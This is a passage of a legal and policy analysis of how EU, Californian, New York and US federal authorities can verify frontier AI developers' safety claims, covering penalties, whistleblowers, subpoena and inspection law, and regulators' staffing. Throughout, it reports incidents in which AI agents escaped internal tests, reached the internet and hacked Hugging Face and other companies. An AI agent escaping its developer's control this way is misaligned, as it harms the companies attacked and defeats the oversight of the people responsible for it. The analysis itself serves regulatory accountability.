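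SB 53 has a similar effect, though it works differently. It bans developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and bans large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban does not require intent, but it exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that carelessly makes a false statement can therefore still violate the law, even if it believed the statement was true. The New York State Senate's *§ 1421. Transparency requirements* (2026) repeats both the ban and the exception.

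These bans do not cover every safety claim. Of the imaginary developer's three statements, the one about biological weapons falls under the bans most easily. A selective account of the developer's tests could be "misleading" even if every word was accurate.

The ban probably doesn't cover the claim about computation, because an operation count is not a statement about catastrophic risk. But a developer that understated its count to stay under the threshold would still have to produce a framework and reports on its releases, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty for each missing document.

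It is unclear whether SB 53 covers the claim about escape. The developer would say that an agent on one small company's servers causes far less harm than the law counts as catastrophic. The Attorney General could answer that the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes evading the developer's control, so a statement about whether agents escape concerns how the company manages that risk. The Attorney General's reading fits the wording better, but no court seems to have considered it.

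The AI Act has no equivalent ban on false public statements. Article 101 punishes a provider that "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", but it is unclear whether this includes information nobody formally requested. The Commission's summary mentions only "requested information", which suggests the narrower reading. This could matter often, because the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. An official who hears something important in one of these dialogues should ask for it again in a formal request.

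### When concealment pays

Economists use a simple condition for deterrence. Let $G$ be what a company gains by concealing something, $F$ the penalty, and $p$ the chance that it ends up paying. A company that cares only about money, and keeps the gain even if someone catches it, will be deterred if

$$p \times F > G$$

Take a developer with a turnover of 30 billion that would gain 50 million by hiding a bad test result, perhaps because it could release a model a few weeks earlier. All the amounts are in one currency for simplicity. The maximum EU fine is 3% of 30 billion, or 900 million, so the chance of paying has to exceed

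$$\frac{50}{900} \approx 5.6\%$$

If a company gains 50 million by lying and the only penalty is 1 million, it comes out 49 million ahead even if the state catches every lie.

The result depends partly on the assumption that the company keeps its gain even if it is caught. If it also lost the 50 million, the 1 million penalty would deter it once the chance of detection passed 98%.

The maximum fine is also a poor guide to the fine a company should expect. When setting the amount, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and any commitments the provider has made, including under a code of practice. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

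There is a precedent in merger law. When Facebook wanted to buy WhatsApp in 2014, it told the European Commission that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it might link them. The Commission found that Facebook staff had known in 2014 that matching was possible, and in May 2017 it fined the company €110 million for giving misleading information twice. The fine was about 0.44% of Facebook's turnover, although the law allowed up to 1% for each infringement.

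| Penalty for the developer with a turnover of 30 billion | Amount | Chance of paying needed to deter a gain of 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| EU maximum, 3% | 900 million | 5.6% |
| Same share of turnover as Facebook's fine, 0.44% | 132 million | 38% |
| New York, one repeat violation | 3 million | Impossible |
| California, one violation | 1 million | Impossible |

A 38% chance of detecting a lie would be hard to achieve. Facebook's false answer was discovered because WhatsApp launched a feature that contradicted it, but an AI developer is unlikely to launch anything that reveals an old test result.

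The state penalties may be larger than the table suggests, because they apply per violation and neither law defines how to count violations. If the developer were sure to be caught, it would take 51 violations in California, or 18 in New York, for the maximum penalties to outweigh the gain. A false sentence repeated in a framework, a release report and several quarterly summaries might count as five or six violations.

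Penalties can add up faster under California's general consumer laws. These allow only $2,500 per violation, but courts have counted thousands of violations in one marketing campaign. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. A prosecutor who can show that an AI company deceived its customers may therefore do better to use those laws than SB 53.

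A developer caught hiding information can lose more than the fine. Customers may cancel contracts, investors may sue, and people harmed by the model can show a jury that the company knew of the danger. If these losses came to $500 million, California's $1 million penalty would add little to them, and a detection chance of about 10% would be enough to deter the developer.

But the company suffers these losses only if someone discovers the lie. In the EU, the fine is already large enough that a modest chance of discovery would deter most concealment. In California, a published statement that is shown to be false may damage the company more than the penalty does. Larger fines would help the states, but officials there and in the EU would still need evidence of the lie.

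The European Commission can also run out of time to impose a fine. Its procedural rules normally give it five years from the conduct. An information request or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five-year period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding time spent in court. If a company's lie ends in 2026 and nobody asks about it before 2032, the Commission can no longer fine the company for it.

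### Employees who know

A few people inside the company can change the calculation. Suppose six employees know that the developer hid the bad result, and each independently has a 1% chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1 - 0.99^6 \approx 5.9\%$$

That would be just enough to deter the developer if every report led to the maximum EU fine. If the fine were 0.44% of turnover, as Facebook's was, 48 employees would have to know. If legal protection raised each person's chance of speaking from 1% to 5%, ten would be enough to deter the developer with the same fine.

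SB 53 gives special protection to *covered employees*, who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to silence them, and it must tell them about these rights.

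An employee who sues over retaliation has a fairly good chance of proving it. If the employee shows that their report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can order a temporary remedy while the case continues, and the company may have to pay the employee's legal fees.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to whoever made a report, and share reports each quarter with directors and officers who are not accused in them. The channel might have helped at OpenAI in May, when staff saw models reaching the internet, if one of those employees had thought the usual managers were responding too slowly.

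Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits SB 53 with protecting internal reports and requiring employers to post notices of employees' rights. But its definition of a covered employee is narrow, and a network engineer who notices a strange connection may not qualify because they have no formal responsibility for safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law protects all employees who report violations of state or federal law to a government agency. The engineer can rely on that law if the company has publicly denied any escape, because a materially false denial may itself violate SB 53. An engineer who sees something dangerous but lawful has much less protection. Staff of an outside testing firm also appear to fall outside SB 53's whistleblower protections, although they may know exactly which results a developer left out.

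New York removed the whistleblower section when it amended the RAISE Act. The removal matters less because section 740 of the state's Labor Law already protects employees, former employees and many independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

In the EU, anyone can report to the AI Office through an online whistleblower tool that opened in November 2025. They can do so anonymously and in any official EU language, and officials can send follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The inbox may be the most useful feature for checking claims, since an engineer who knows which server holds the missing logs can tell officials exactly what to demand from the company.

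Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also applied to reports of AI Act violations. It covers employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff. They need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, and they may go to the authorities without telling the company first. They can also go public in some cases, for example if the authorities fail to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. National laws put the Directive into effect, so the details vary by country.

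The people most likely to know about an escape, however, work in San Francisco. The Directive may not protect an American employee with an American contract, and SB 53 does not list the AI Office among those a covered employee may tell. California's general whistleblower law covers reports of violations of state, federal or local rules, but not of the AI Act. An engineer there would be safer reporting to California's Attorney General. But SB 53 lets the Attorney General forward employees' reports only to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, so the evidence might never reach the AI Office.

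### Penalties so far

As of 5 December 2026, no authority is publicly known to have imposed a penalty on an AI developer under the AI Act's rules for models, SB 53 or section 705. New York cannot impose one under the RAISE Act until the act takes effect in January. The Commission has not yet opened proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic, so an EU fine this year is very unlikely. Stanciuc reports that the expected cases concern agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other companies.

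California has gone further than the EU. At the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena in his investigation of the Hugging Face attack (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November, he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026).

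California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). He blames the lack of safeguards for a hack by a "rogue" AI agent (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). His suit also alleges that the company made deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

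To prove that accusation, the state will have to show what OpenAI said about its safety and what was happening inside the company. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can question the staff who saw models reaching the internet in May and ask whom they told.

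## Legal limits on what officials can reach

California's lawsuit against OpenAI appears to rest on general laws, such as public nuisance, that make no exception for models in testing. The European Commission faces an extra obstacle because the AI Act exempts much of what developers do before releasing a model, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped during internal tests.

### Does the AI Act cover a model in testing?

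Under Article 2(8), as reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, the Act does not cover "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market. A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, even for free.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks this settles the matter. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", a remark repeated in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He also called it a stretch to treat an agent as "put into service" because it got out of a test.

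Other parts of the Act support this reading. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before release. Recital 25 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) extends the exemption to product-oriented research, so a company can rely on it even while preparing a model for sale. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, quotes the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori, who describes the Act as "product legislation" built around the moment something reaches the market.

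The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. That definition fits OpenAI's test badly because, although the agents hacked a real company, OpenAI intended them to stay inside the test environment.

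The Commission has given two different answers about how the Act applies to models in testing. The official who spoke to Euronews ruled out enforcing the Act during testing, but did not rule it out once an escaped model affects the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory, and the attack on Hugging Face affected customers in the EU. The Commission gave Soares a broader answer, that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of the main training run until the model is retired.

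The official's version has little support in the text, because the Act's scope depends mostly on who supplies or uses a product in the EU and hardly at all on where harm occurs. In competition law, the EU's Court of Justice accepted in *Intel v Commission* (2017) that the Commission can act against conduct abroad that has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. But that rule addresses the objection that a company acted outside the EU, and it doesn't override Article 2(8), which exempts a type of activity wherever it happens.

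The broader version has more support. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. The word "development" suggests that the duty covers at least some of the period before release. Freshfields, a law firm, reads Recitals 114 and 115 as requiring risk assessment and cybersecurity throughout a model's lifecycle. Providers may also have to notify the Commission about a model before they finish training it.

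The Commission seems to have acted on this view already. According to Soares, OpenAI's models got out of a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file the incident report the Act required. The Act could have required that report only if the duty to report incidents applies during tests.

Defenders of the exemption can reasonably reply that "development" could refer to risks that a company builds into a model and must have assessed by the time it releases the model. The recitals cannot settle the question, because a recital cannot override an article. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites several EU judgments for this rule.

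### Which model escaped

Much of this dispute may depend on whether each model was already on the market. Article 2(8) protects work on a model only until that model goes on the market, so it does not cover later tests. At least one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. If released models were also involved, the Commission can investigate those without winning the argument about testing.

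An unreleased version may not be exempt either. The Commission's guidelines count a model's lifecycle from its large pre-training run and, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, treat the provider's later work on it as part of the same model. If OpenAI had released one version and was testing another from the same run, the Commission could argue that the model was already on the market. The job logs discussed earlier trace each set of weights back through its checkpoints, so they would show whether two versions share a run.

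A company may also bring a new model within the Act by using it at work. Pistillo builds the argument in steps:

1. The company builds the model into a tool, such as a coding agent.
2. It makes the tool available to its own staff in the EU, which arguably counts as putting an AI system into service.
3. Under Recital 97, a model that its provider has built into such a system counts as being on the market.

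The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A coding agent that helps build the company's next product could well fall outside that exception. According to Pistillo, OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, so a model can be available inside a company long before release. Pistillo adds that if the Act did not cover internal use of general-purpose models, it could apply to a company's weaker internal systems but not to its most capable ones. Still, Pistillo calls the question open.

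| Model that escaped | Best argument that the Act applies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Already released | The exemption ended at release | The provider may say that the test concerned a different model |
| Unreleased version of a released model | Both versions belong to one lifecycle | The guidelines do not bind the courts |
| New model that staff in the EU use at work | The provider has put it into service | The use may be purely internal |
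| New model used only in tests | Article 55 covers risks from development | Article 2(8) exempts testing before release |

Scannell is probably right about the last row but probably wrong about the first. Stanciuc reports the argument that the incidents show a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument is therefore strongest where the Commission can tie it to a released model. The Commission could then argue that OpenAI or Anthropic should have assessed the risk of that model escaping, and use the test as evidence that the company had not done so properly.

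The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can settle the Act's meaning. The Court could do so if a company refused to answer questions about a test, was fined, and challenged the fine. OpenAI and Anthropic have both answered, so the Court may not rule on it until after the Commission decides whether either company broke the Act.

Even if the Commission wins, some of its powers are poorly suited to unreleased models. For example, it cannot withdraw a model that is not on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down one model and is now using another. Binding commitments about how the provider runs its tests would be more useful in such a case.

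### Older models and foreign providers

Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, under *Article 111*. GPT-5 does not qualify for this extension because OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025. The Commission can ask a provider about an older model before the 2027 deadline, but it would struggle to show that it needs the answer to assess compliance with duties that do not yet bind the provider.

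This gap should matter less each month as developers replace their models, but the Commission's broad idea of a lifecycle could widen it. If every version from one pre-training run is the same model, a company could argue that a version it released in 2026 is an old model, because an earlier version from the same run was on sale in July 2025. The Commission would then have to argue against the same broad reading it needs to cover unreleased versions. It might reply that the extra time covers only versions on sale in 2025, but it would do better to say so in its guidelines before a case arises.

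Distance is a more lasting problem. The Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A foreign provider must first appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps the technical documentation for ten years after release and gives it to the AI Office on a reasoned request. A representative who has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the Office why. That warning would be valuable because it doesn't come from the provider. But the representative's file contains documents the company drew up, and the connection logs and weights will usually be held elsewhere.

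The Commission can order a company to send records from California to Brussels. If the company refuses, EU officials cannot seize them there, and American courts have traditionally declined to enforce other countries' penalties. The Commission would have to collect a fine from the company's assets in Europe or restrict its models there. Both threats are serious for a developer with millions of European customers, but much less so for one that gives its weights away online and has no European office, because people who have downloaded a model can keep running it.

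Chinese developers may face conflicting legal duties. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without government approval. If the EU's AI Office counts as such a body, a developer in Hangzhou could break Chinese law by answering its request and EU law by ignoring it.

Distance hinders testing less than inspection. Officials in Brussels can query a model in California through an API, but they need the company's cooperation for deeper access. California's Attorney General has a large practical advantage because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in the state.

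### What the US Constitution requires of a subpoena

American developers can raise constitutional objections, but these are weak against demands for documents. In *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), newspaper publishers refused to give federal officials their records on wages and hours, arguing in part that the wage law did not cover them. The Supreme Court held that officials did not have to prove coverage first. The officials needed a lawful purpose, and their demand had to be relevant to it and specific enough.

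Under that holding, much of the European dispute over testing would not have arisen. An American agency can normally demand records to find out whether a law covers a company. So a developer could not refuse to give California's Attorney General its job logs by claiming that its training run stayed below 10²⁶ operations.

The Court went further in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), after the Federal Trade Commission ordered salt producers to file reports showing how they were obeying an earlier order against them. The Court compared the agency to a grand jury, which needs no evidence of a violation before it investigates. California's Supreme Court later used this reasoning in *Brovelli*, the case that supports the state Attorney General's subpoenas. The two federal cases limit both subpoenas and ordered reports, including those under section 705, which adds conditions of its own.

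A demand can still be too broad. A demand for "all documents about safety" would invite a challenge, while one for "the outgoing connection records of these 43 groups of machines for July" is large but definite. The company can ask a judge to narrow a subpoena before it has to comply, which protects it from overreaching officials but also lets it delay.

A company cannot refuse to hand over records on the ground that they would incriminate it. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the person who keeps a company's records cannot withhold them either, even if they would incriminate that person. But an engineer called to testify can refuse to answer a question if a truthful answer might expose that engineer to prosecution.

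Officials have a harder time obtaining a company's confidential communications with its lawyers. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court protected what employees had told the company's lawyers during an internal investigation. A developer that puts its lawyers in charge of investigating a model's escape may therefore be able to withhold the interview notes. The protection does not cover the underlying facts, so investigators can still demand the logs and question the engineers who were interviewed.

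### Inspections without a warrant

Norman See refused to let a fire inspector into his locked Seattle warehouse without a warrant, and was convicted and fined $100. In *See v. Seattle* (1967), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction, holding that officials need a warrant to enter the private parts of business premises if the owner objects.

An administrative warrant is easier to get than a criminal search warrant. In a companion case, *Camara v. Municipal Court*, the Court allowed judges to issue one under a reasonable inspection plan, without evidence that the owner had done anything wrong. A future AI regulator could plan to visit each of five frontier developers twice a year, and a judge could approve every visit even if none of them was under suspicion. The judge can also issue the warrant without notifying the company first, so officials could still arrive unannounced.

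Officials can sometimes skip the warrant in a *closely regulated industry*, where the government has supervised businesses so thoroughly that owners should expect inspections. *New York v. Burger* (1987) concerned a Brooklyn junkyard where police found stolen cars. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions for such inspections:

- The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
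- Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to make the rules work.
- The statute must tell owners to expect inspections and must limit when, where and what officials may inspect.

Frontier AI would probably meet the first condition. It might also meet the second, since a company with a day's warning could delete logs, though officials can address that risk by getting a warrant in secret. Section 705 would probably fail the third condition, because its inspection clause barely specifies when officials may inspect or what they may examine.

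A more basic difficulty is whether AI development counts as closely regulated at all. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. It noted that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running junkyards. The Court found that hotels did not qualify because nothing about running one poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare".

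AI developers warn that their own products could help to make weapons or escape human control, so the government could more easily argue that AI is dangerous than that hotels are. But the Court also looks at how thoroughly the government regulates the industry. California's frontier law is less than a year old and mostly requires companies to publish documents, so a court today would probably not count AI developers among the closely regulated industries. If Congress required a licence to release a frontier model, with set inspection rules, the government would have a much stronger case.

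Stationing evaluators permanently in a developer's office could also count as a taking of property, which the government normally has to pay for. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. However, the Court said that health and safety inspections would generally not count as takings, at least where the government requires access as a condition of a licence or similar benefit. The government would therefore be less likely to owe compensation if Congress made access a condition of permission to release a dangerous model than if it simply gave evaluators a right to stay in the office.

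These cases limit officials' power to enter a company's premises, and probably also their power to insist on running tests on its machines. The lack of a good statute is still the larger obstacle, because a regulator that had one would lose little in practice by getting a warrant or letting the company go to court first.

### Trade secrets and compelled speech

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's power to disclose confidential test data the company had submitted to register its pesticides, or to use that data to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets are property. It held that the government might have to pay compensation for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law had promised confidentiality, but not for data submitted later, because Monsanto knew by then what the agency could do with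 it.

*Monsanto* limits what officials publish or pass on more than what they collect. An agency can demand raw test results under a promise of secrecy and use them to check a developer's claim without taking the developer's property. If it promised to keep a training method secret and then published it, it might owe the developer a lot of compensation.

States have less legal freedom when they order a company to publish an actual secret. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act allow redactions, which make a similar challenge harder to win but leave the public with less information to check.

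The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts usually allow a state to require factual, uncontroversial statements about a product, and judge other compelled statements more strictly. *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals held that these reports forced companies to express opinions on contested subjects, and that the requirement was probably unconstitutional. The court suggested that California could have asked whether a company moderated such content without making it define the categories. In 2025 the state agreed not to enforce the disputed parts.

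A developer could make a similar argument against SB 53, which requires a company to explain the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous and how it manages catastrophic risk. Those are partly matters of opinion. But the statute defines catastrophic risk, and whether a model can help make a nerve agent is closer to a question of product safety than what counts as hate speech. The requirement to report test results looks even less open to challenge. The ban on false statements raises a different issue, because the First Amendment does not protect a company that misleads its customers about what it sells.

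Elon Musk's company xAI made several of these arguments in December 2025, when it challenged AB 2013, a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their generative AI's training data. The company argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels speech and is too vague. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had described its secrets in very general terms. The ruling was preliminary, and a company that identifies a particular secret may do better.

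Compelled-speech law can block rules that require a company to write reports about itself, though such reports are the weakest evidence for checking its conduct. It is much less of an obstacle to demands for logs and test records that already exist. A state that lost a First Amendment case over its reporting rules could still subpoena those records, as long as it was investigating a possible violation of a law still in force.

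| Power | Leading US cases | What officials need |
|---|---|---|
| Demand records or special reports | *Oklahoma Press*, *Morton Salt* | Legal authority and a relevant, definite demand |
| Enter private premises over an objection | *See* | A warrant, which can rest on a neutral inspection plan |
| Enter without a warrant | *Burger*, *Patel* | A closely regulated industry and a statute that limits inspectors |
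| Publish or share trade secrets | *Monsanto* | Advance warning that they may do so, or compensation |
| Make companies publish statements | *X Corp.* | A strong justification if the statements go beyond uncontroversial facts |

### The European counterparts

EU law limits requests mainly through two principles. *Necessity* means officials may ask only for what they need, and *proportionality* means the burden on the company must be reasonable for the purpose. The General Court applied both in *Meta v Commission* (T-451/20), a competition case decided in May 2023. The Commission had ordered Meta, then called Facebook, to hand over internal documents containing particular search terms. The company objected that some terms, such as "big question" and "not good for us", were ordinary phrases that would bring in large amounts of irrelevant and private material.

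The Court ruled for the Commission. It held that officials needed reasonable grounds to think a search would help their investigation, but that a search could be lawful even if it turned up many irrelevant documents. Meta appealed. If courts apply the same approach to Article 91, the AI Office could order a developer to search its messages for casual phrases.

The company did win a safeguard for sensitive personal information, such as employees' medical details. In 2020 the Court's president temporarily suspended the request for documents containing such information. The Commission then agreed to examine them in a virtual data room, with the company's lawyers present, before adding any to its file. This procedure would also suit records of private conversations with a chatbot.

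The rule on forced admissions comes from *Orkem v Commission* (1989), which concerned a suspected cartel in plastics. The Court of Justice held that the Commission can make a company supply facts and existing documents, even if they help to prove a violation. It cannot make the company give answers that amount to admitting the violation, because proving that is the Commission's job. The Court based this limit on the general right of defence, so it probably also applies to Article 91 of the AI Act.

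When investigating an escape, the Commission could probably demand every alert from the test machines in May and require an answer to "When did the security team first read this alert?" It probably could not insist on an answer to "Why did you fail to assess this risk as Article 55 requires?" *Orkem* gives a company slightly more protection than American law does, and encourages officials to ask about facts, since those answers are usually easier to check.

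Lawyers' documents may have less protection in Europe than in the United States. In EU competition cases, confidentiality covers communications with independent lawyers entitled to practise in the European Economic Area, but not with in-house lawyers. If the AI Office follows the same rule, it might be able to demand a San Francisco law firm's investigation report that an American investigator could not get.

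Developers cannot refuse a request from the Commission just because the information includes trade secrets. Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act expressly provide for the Commission to receive trade secrets and require it to treat them under the Act's confidentiality rules.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Neither American state law would help officials if the federal government displaced it. Congress can override state laws on interstate commerce, but it has so far declined to do so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in December lawmakers left a similar measure out of the annual defence bill.

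President Trump then tried an executive order. On 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous. He also threatened some states' broadband funding and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state rules.

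An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. The argument about interstate commerce became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, even though the law mostly affected farmers in other states. Claims about compelled speech look more promising for the government because of *X Corp.*, and the order mentions state laws that force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

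In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. In April the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, and Colorado's legislature replaced the law in May. No court appears to have blocked SB 53 or the RAISE Act because of the order.

As of 5 December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three main frontier AI bills before Congress would override stronger state laws. Anthropic's draft would have overridden some of them, but after criticism the company said it would rewrite the wording.

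The effect of any future federal override would depend on its scope. If Congress displaced only laws written for AI, California would lose SB 53's filings and its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, but the state's Attorney General would keep the power to subpoena a developer under general consumer law. A broader ban on state interference with AI development could remove that power too, and might end cases such as the one against OpenAI before anyone testifies.

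## Whether regulators can use the access they may demand

Even if courts upheld every power described so far, and a developer sent the AI Office its weights, job logs and the transcripts of 141,006 test runs, someone at the Office would still have to make sense of them. Officials who can't would have to ask the company what the records mean, and would end up with another account written by the company.

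### What a serious check uses up

METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 gives a rough idea of how much labour it takes to use such access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 27.5 person-weeks for one question at one company that had agreed to help.

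The AI Office has more than 40 people in its safety unit. If 20 of them did nothing else for 44 weeks a year, they could carry out

$$\frac{20 \times 44}{27.5} = 32$$

assessments of this size. With only about five frontier developers, 32 a year would be a lot. But METR's staff measure AI capabilities for a living, and Anthropic's researchers explained the data to them. Officials would get through far fewer if they were new to the work or if the company answered only through its lawyers.

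Regulators would also need several kinds of specialist. To check the imaginary developer's claim about weapons, the Office would need a biologist who knows which steps stop an amateur. It would need a network engineer to check the claim about escapes, and someone who has run large training jobs to check the claim about computation.

Testing models is also getting harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports this for the skills that matter in AI research. Once a model answers nearly every question in a test correctly, a better model gets much the same score, so someone has to write harder questions.

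Even specialists may be unable to verify some claims for now. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough to refute. Cotra works at METR, so this is an insider's view of the field. The problem would be severe if the developer claimed that its model would never *try* to escape, but it hardly affects the claim about computation, which depends on arithmetic and records.

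**Computing power** costs less than one might expect. If the imaginary developer's model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, the file is two terabytes. It would fit in the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each, or 32 with some working space. At $2 per chip-hour, officials could run 32 chips for a month for about $46,000.

Tests of agents can cost much more, because the failures that matter may be rare. Anthropic's first review found three escapes in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. Officials would need about 141,000 runs of their own to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that rare. At an assumed $20 of computing per run, those would cost about $2.8 million.

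A shortage of **time** is harder to fix with money. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so an eleven-week check that began with the first release would have ended at about the time of the second or later. The result could still show whether the company had told the truth about GPT-5.6, but it would come too late to protect most users. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that a company may already be using a new model to build the next one while outsiders are still studying the previous one. Officials can save some time by writing their tests and arranging access before a release.

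Security is a burden even for an evaluator that holds no model weights. METR (2026) described two incidents on its systems. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's public-facing systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had accidentally left exposed. They failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A government office that held the weights of several rival companies would attract more capable attackers.

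Model weights and dangerous test results need different protection. A thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy two terabytes of weights in about four and a half hours. If the regulator capped outgoing traffic at one megabyte per second, copying them would take about 23 days, and somebody would probably notice. The cap would not protect a model's one-page answer on how to make a virus more dangerous, because an employee could photograph it.

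### Staff and money at each regulator

The AI Office had more than 125 staff in autumn 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Before the Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026, the Commission told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit. Most of that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Forkast, a trade publication, estimates that the Office will have about 165 staff once it fills its latest vacancies.

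Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for the supervision of general-purpose models by 2030. The Office now has about 165 staff, but that total includes people who promote AI research and its use in industry. If the safety unit's 40 people are the right starting point, the Office has to add 30 supervisors a year to reach 160. It grew by about 40 people in the past year across all its units, so at that rate it could meet the target only by putting most new recruits into supervision. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, asked for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone.

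Pay is part of the Office's difficulty in hiring. Transformer found job postings at the Office with salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million. The Office can hire only EU citizens, and hiring takes months, so some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. At least two of its staff left in 2025 for the UK's AI Security Institute, which pays above normal civil service rates and recruits from nearly all nationalities for many technical posts.

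The British institute had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. But Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the institute tests models only when companies let it.

The AI Office can hire outsiders under the rules described earlier. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety over three years. METR says it gives the Office technical assistance. National authorities probably have few specialists to spare. According to Marcelin, only eight of the 27 member states were on the Commission's list of contact points for the Act by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

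In the United States, the Commerce Department has both legal power and technical skill, but in different offices. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which ran the 2024 survey, had a budget of about $191 million that year, mostly for export controls. There is no public sign that it has tested a frontier model. CAISI tests models, but only by agreement with the companies. Congress set aside only up to $10 million for its predecessor in fiscal year 2024. The Commerce Secretary oversees both offices and could have CAISI's engineers write the Bureau's questions and read the answers.

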